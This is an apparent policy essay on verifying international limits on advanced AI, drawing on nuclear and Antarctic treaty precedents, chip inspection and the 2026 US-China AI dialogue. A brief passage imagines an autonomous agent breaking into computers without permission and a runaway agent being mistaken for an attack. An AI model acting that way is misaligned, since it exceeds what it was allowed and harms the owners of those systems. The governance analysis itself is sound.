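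The most credible penalty for breaking an agreement is probably that the other side resumes development, which it can do without anyone's permission. Governments could also impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or, in the extreme case, sabotage the cheater's data centres. All of these penalties fail if the cheater gains a decisive advantage first, so inspectors have to find the violation early.

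How early inspectors must detect a large training run to catch it before it finishes depends on how many chips a country has. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second. If it manages 40 per cent of that in training, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The run would last more than nine months on 10,000 chips, but only 29 days on 100,000. An annual inspection might catch the slower run but could easily miss the faster one.

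### What inspectors could check

| Item | How to check it | Intrusion required | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, visits | None for images, some for visits | Small or underground sites |
| Power use | Grid records, meters | Access to utilities' data | Private generators, the purpose of the computing |
| Chips | Factory records, serial numbers, random counts | Inspectors in factories and data centres | Smuggled or older chips |
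| Training runs | Records from the chips, repeated calculations | Access to confidential code and data | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Software advances | Interviews, informants, research records | Close surveillance of researchers | Ideas that nobody writes down |
| Stolen models | Searches of computers and storage | Almost unlimited searches | A copy on one portable drive |

Satellite images and power records are good for finding very large AI projects. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. But 10,000 chips use only 14 megawatts, as much as an ordinary factory might use. Neither method shows whether a data centre is training a new model or streaming films.

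Advanced chips are a better target because few factories can make them. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for monitoring factories. American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and their counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah for most of that time. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips leaving a factory and then track them to registered data centres. But the most important factories are in Taiwan, and Beijing would object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state.

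Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 at random, and can recognise the forbidden work, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. Random checks cannot find chips the country never declared, so the original count has to be accurate. A 2 per cent error in a count of 5 million chips would leave 100,000 unaccounted for.

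Checking whether chips are being used for forbidden work is harder than counting them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could do this on sealed machines that both sides had examined, so that no code left the building. Governments would still worry that the equipment contained a hidden way to steal the code. A list of every large data centre would also help a rival sabotage them.

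Software progress is the most serious problem for limits on chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in two years, and a cap would have to fall by seven-eighths to stay equally strict. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on chips could therefore work for some years, but probably not permanently.

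### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a much more ambitious form of control for atomic energy. In March 1946 a group led by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and the dangerous plants that processed the ore. The group thought inspection alone would fail, because a peaceful plant could also supply a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions. If the authority alone could legally run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation.

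The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added a rule that no country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by 10 votes to 0 on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

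Much of the disagreement was over the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its closed territory and given up its own atomic programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union was not building some. Under either plan, one side would have had to trust a promise that the other could later break. Stalin had also started a large bomb programme by then, helped by spies, and may not have wanted any deal that stopped it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

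AI shares the conditions that made international control of atomic energy hardest to agree on in 1946. It has both military and commercial uses, one country leads, and proper inspections would mean letting foreigners into some of a country's most valuable industries. Unlike in 1946, a private industry does most of the work, so an international authority would have to take over businesses worth trillions of dollars. Two conditions are more favorable now. Advanced chips come from fewer places than uranium does, and neither side has a monopoly comparable to the American one on atomic weapons, so both could give up something similar at the same time.

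### The Antarctic Treaty

Thirteen years later, the same rivals agreed to open all of Antarctica to inspection. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims, and both reserved the right to make their own.

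Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959 without deciding who owned what. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country can make a new one. Governments can therefore cooperate without giving up their legal positions. The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Article VII lets countries with voting rights send observers to any station at any time, and American teams have inspected Soviet and Chinese stations.

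The Antarctic Treaty succeeded partly because it required countries to give up little. Nobody had a mine or an important military base in Antarctica, nobody lived there permanently, and scientists from the twelve countries had just worked together during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Inspecting a research station revealed few secrets. When mining began to look possible, the members negotiated rules for it in 1988, then abandoned them and banned mining in 1991.

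Banning superintelligence would be like banning Antarctic mining in that nobody would have to give up something they already have. But companies earn money from each step towards superintelligence, whereas nobody earned anything from the steps towards an Antarctic mine. The Antarctic Treaty is therefore a better model for banning particular uses of AI that no army relies on yet, such as automated nuclear launch. Countries could also follow the treaty by agreeing on narrower rules without settling who leads in AI, as its signatories did without settling their territorial claims. However, a weapon's software is much harder to inspect than an Antarctic base.

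### The US-China dialogue on "super intelligence"

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far tried only talks, a smaller step than either treaty. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel lapsed after the change of administration in Washington. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China saw such talks mostly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks.

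The US and Chinese governments tried again after Trump visited China in May 2026, when Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

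Trump and Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, so the talks cover AI in general, not just systems far more capable than people. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify an alert.

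American officials immediately set limits on the talks with China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump claimed a lead over China of at least a year, well above Epoch's seven-month average, and told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

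Experts told VOA what might trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one if an autonomous agent got into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as from an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

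A quick warning over a channel between the two governments could stop one from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for an attack. But a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. To be believed, a government giving a warning might have to share the agent's records, which could reveal how its best systems work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a crisis depends on how the two sides protect such information.

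On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Over the following week, the US Commerce Department announced its new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. At the end of that week, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

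Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump acknowledged some dangers but said the United States would not permit "globalist" regulation.

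Bessent announced the main result the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in Global Times is more general. Bessent did not define a major operation or explain how either side would check the other's compliance. As with the earlier nuclear promises, merely having a person approve the software's recommendation might satisfy the agreement.

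### Whether cooperation gives away a lead

Supporters of talks argue that some cooperation helps both sides, whichever is ahead. In 1962 the Pentagon official John McNaughton publicly described American work on locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would build its own. The United States lost nothing, because a Soviet weapon that only Soviet leaders could fire was safer for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues make a similar case for joint research on AI safety, which they think might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail.

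The opposing argument is that a leader should not help a rival that is close behind. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. VOA reports him suggesting that September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. Bessent himself maintains that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Safety research can also make models more useful, so sharing it might improve a competitor's products.

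How much a country gives away depends on the kind of agreement. An incident warning reveals little beyond the incident. Exchanging test methods reveals somewhat more, because a test for a dangerous ability can show which abilities a laboratory has seen. A cap on training could erase the leader's whole lead. If both countries stopped at the present American level and China was seven months behind, China could catch up in about seven months.

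The United States would still have far more computing power in reserve, though, and could pull ahead again if the agreement collapsed. That might reassure Americans about signing a cap, but it would give China a reason to demand limits on the number of chips too. Losing a lead is therefore a strong objection to a simple cap but a fairly weak one to an emergency channel.

### Countries outside the two powers

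An agreement between the United States and China would not bind any other country. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. If ten governments each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project to be safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 40 per cent. Developers might also move to a country that had not signed.

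Some outside countries could make an agreement much easier to enforce. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines, chips and materials that both powers need, so they could provide the records for an accurate count. They would expect some influence over the rules in return. Countries without such leverage have mostly turned to the United Nations, whose General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. The United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to Stan.

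The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows what countries might ask for in return for not building the most advanced AI. Most states promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for promised help with civilian nuclear power and a commitment by the existing nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. India refused to sign, arguing that the treaty gave a few countries a permanent privilege, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. If the United States and China reserved the most advanced AI for themselves, India could object for the same reason. Some governments might accept the arrangement if they were given access to the finished systems.

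### Building advanced AI together

Some writers want countries to go further and build the most advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop such AI. Like the authority in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, it would make violations easier to recognise, because any other large project would be illegal. If the consortium worked, its members would also have no reason to race each other.

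William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a looser model. The United States and its partners founded this international organisation in 1964, and it built the first global network of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the American share began at 61 per cent, which made the project acceptable to the US government. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up its own network, so an AI project on this model might unite American allies without ending the rivalry with China.

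A joint project that included both powers would need voting rules. Suppose the United States had 45 per cent of the votes, China 25 per cent and other members 30 per cent. If decisions needed a simple majority, the other members could side with either power and outvote its rival. If they needed two-thirds, the United States could block them alone but China could not. If they needed four-fifths, either power could block a decision, and the project might be unable to act in an emergency. Baruch and Gromyko had much the same dispute over the veto.

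Many people also fear the power such a project would have if it succeeded. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with superintelligence could replace anarchy between states with a hierarchy. An international monopoly would create a hierarchy deliberately. Its managers could become impossible to remove, and no independent project would exist to resist them. Members could reduce this danger by designing the chips to run only with codes from several governments, and by letting outside experts examine the system's instructions.

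A government could seize any of the project's data centres on its territory. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in 1956, although the company's shareholders were mostly foreign. Acheson and Lilienthal's group proposed spreading atomic plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would still have theirs. Dividing the AI project's computers between the United States and China would likewise prevent either from seizing all of them. But if the partnership broke down, each would have half of the computers and probably a copy of the most advanced model in the world.
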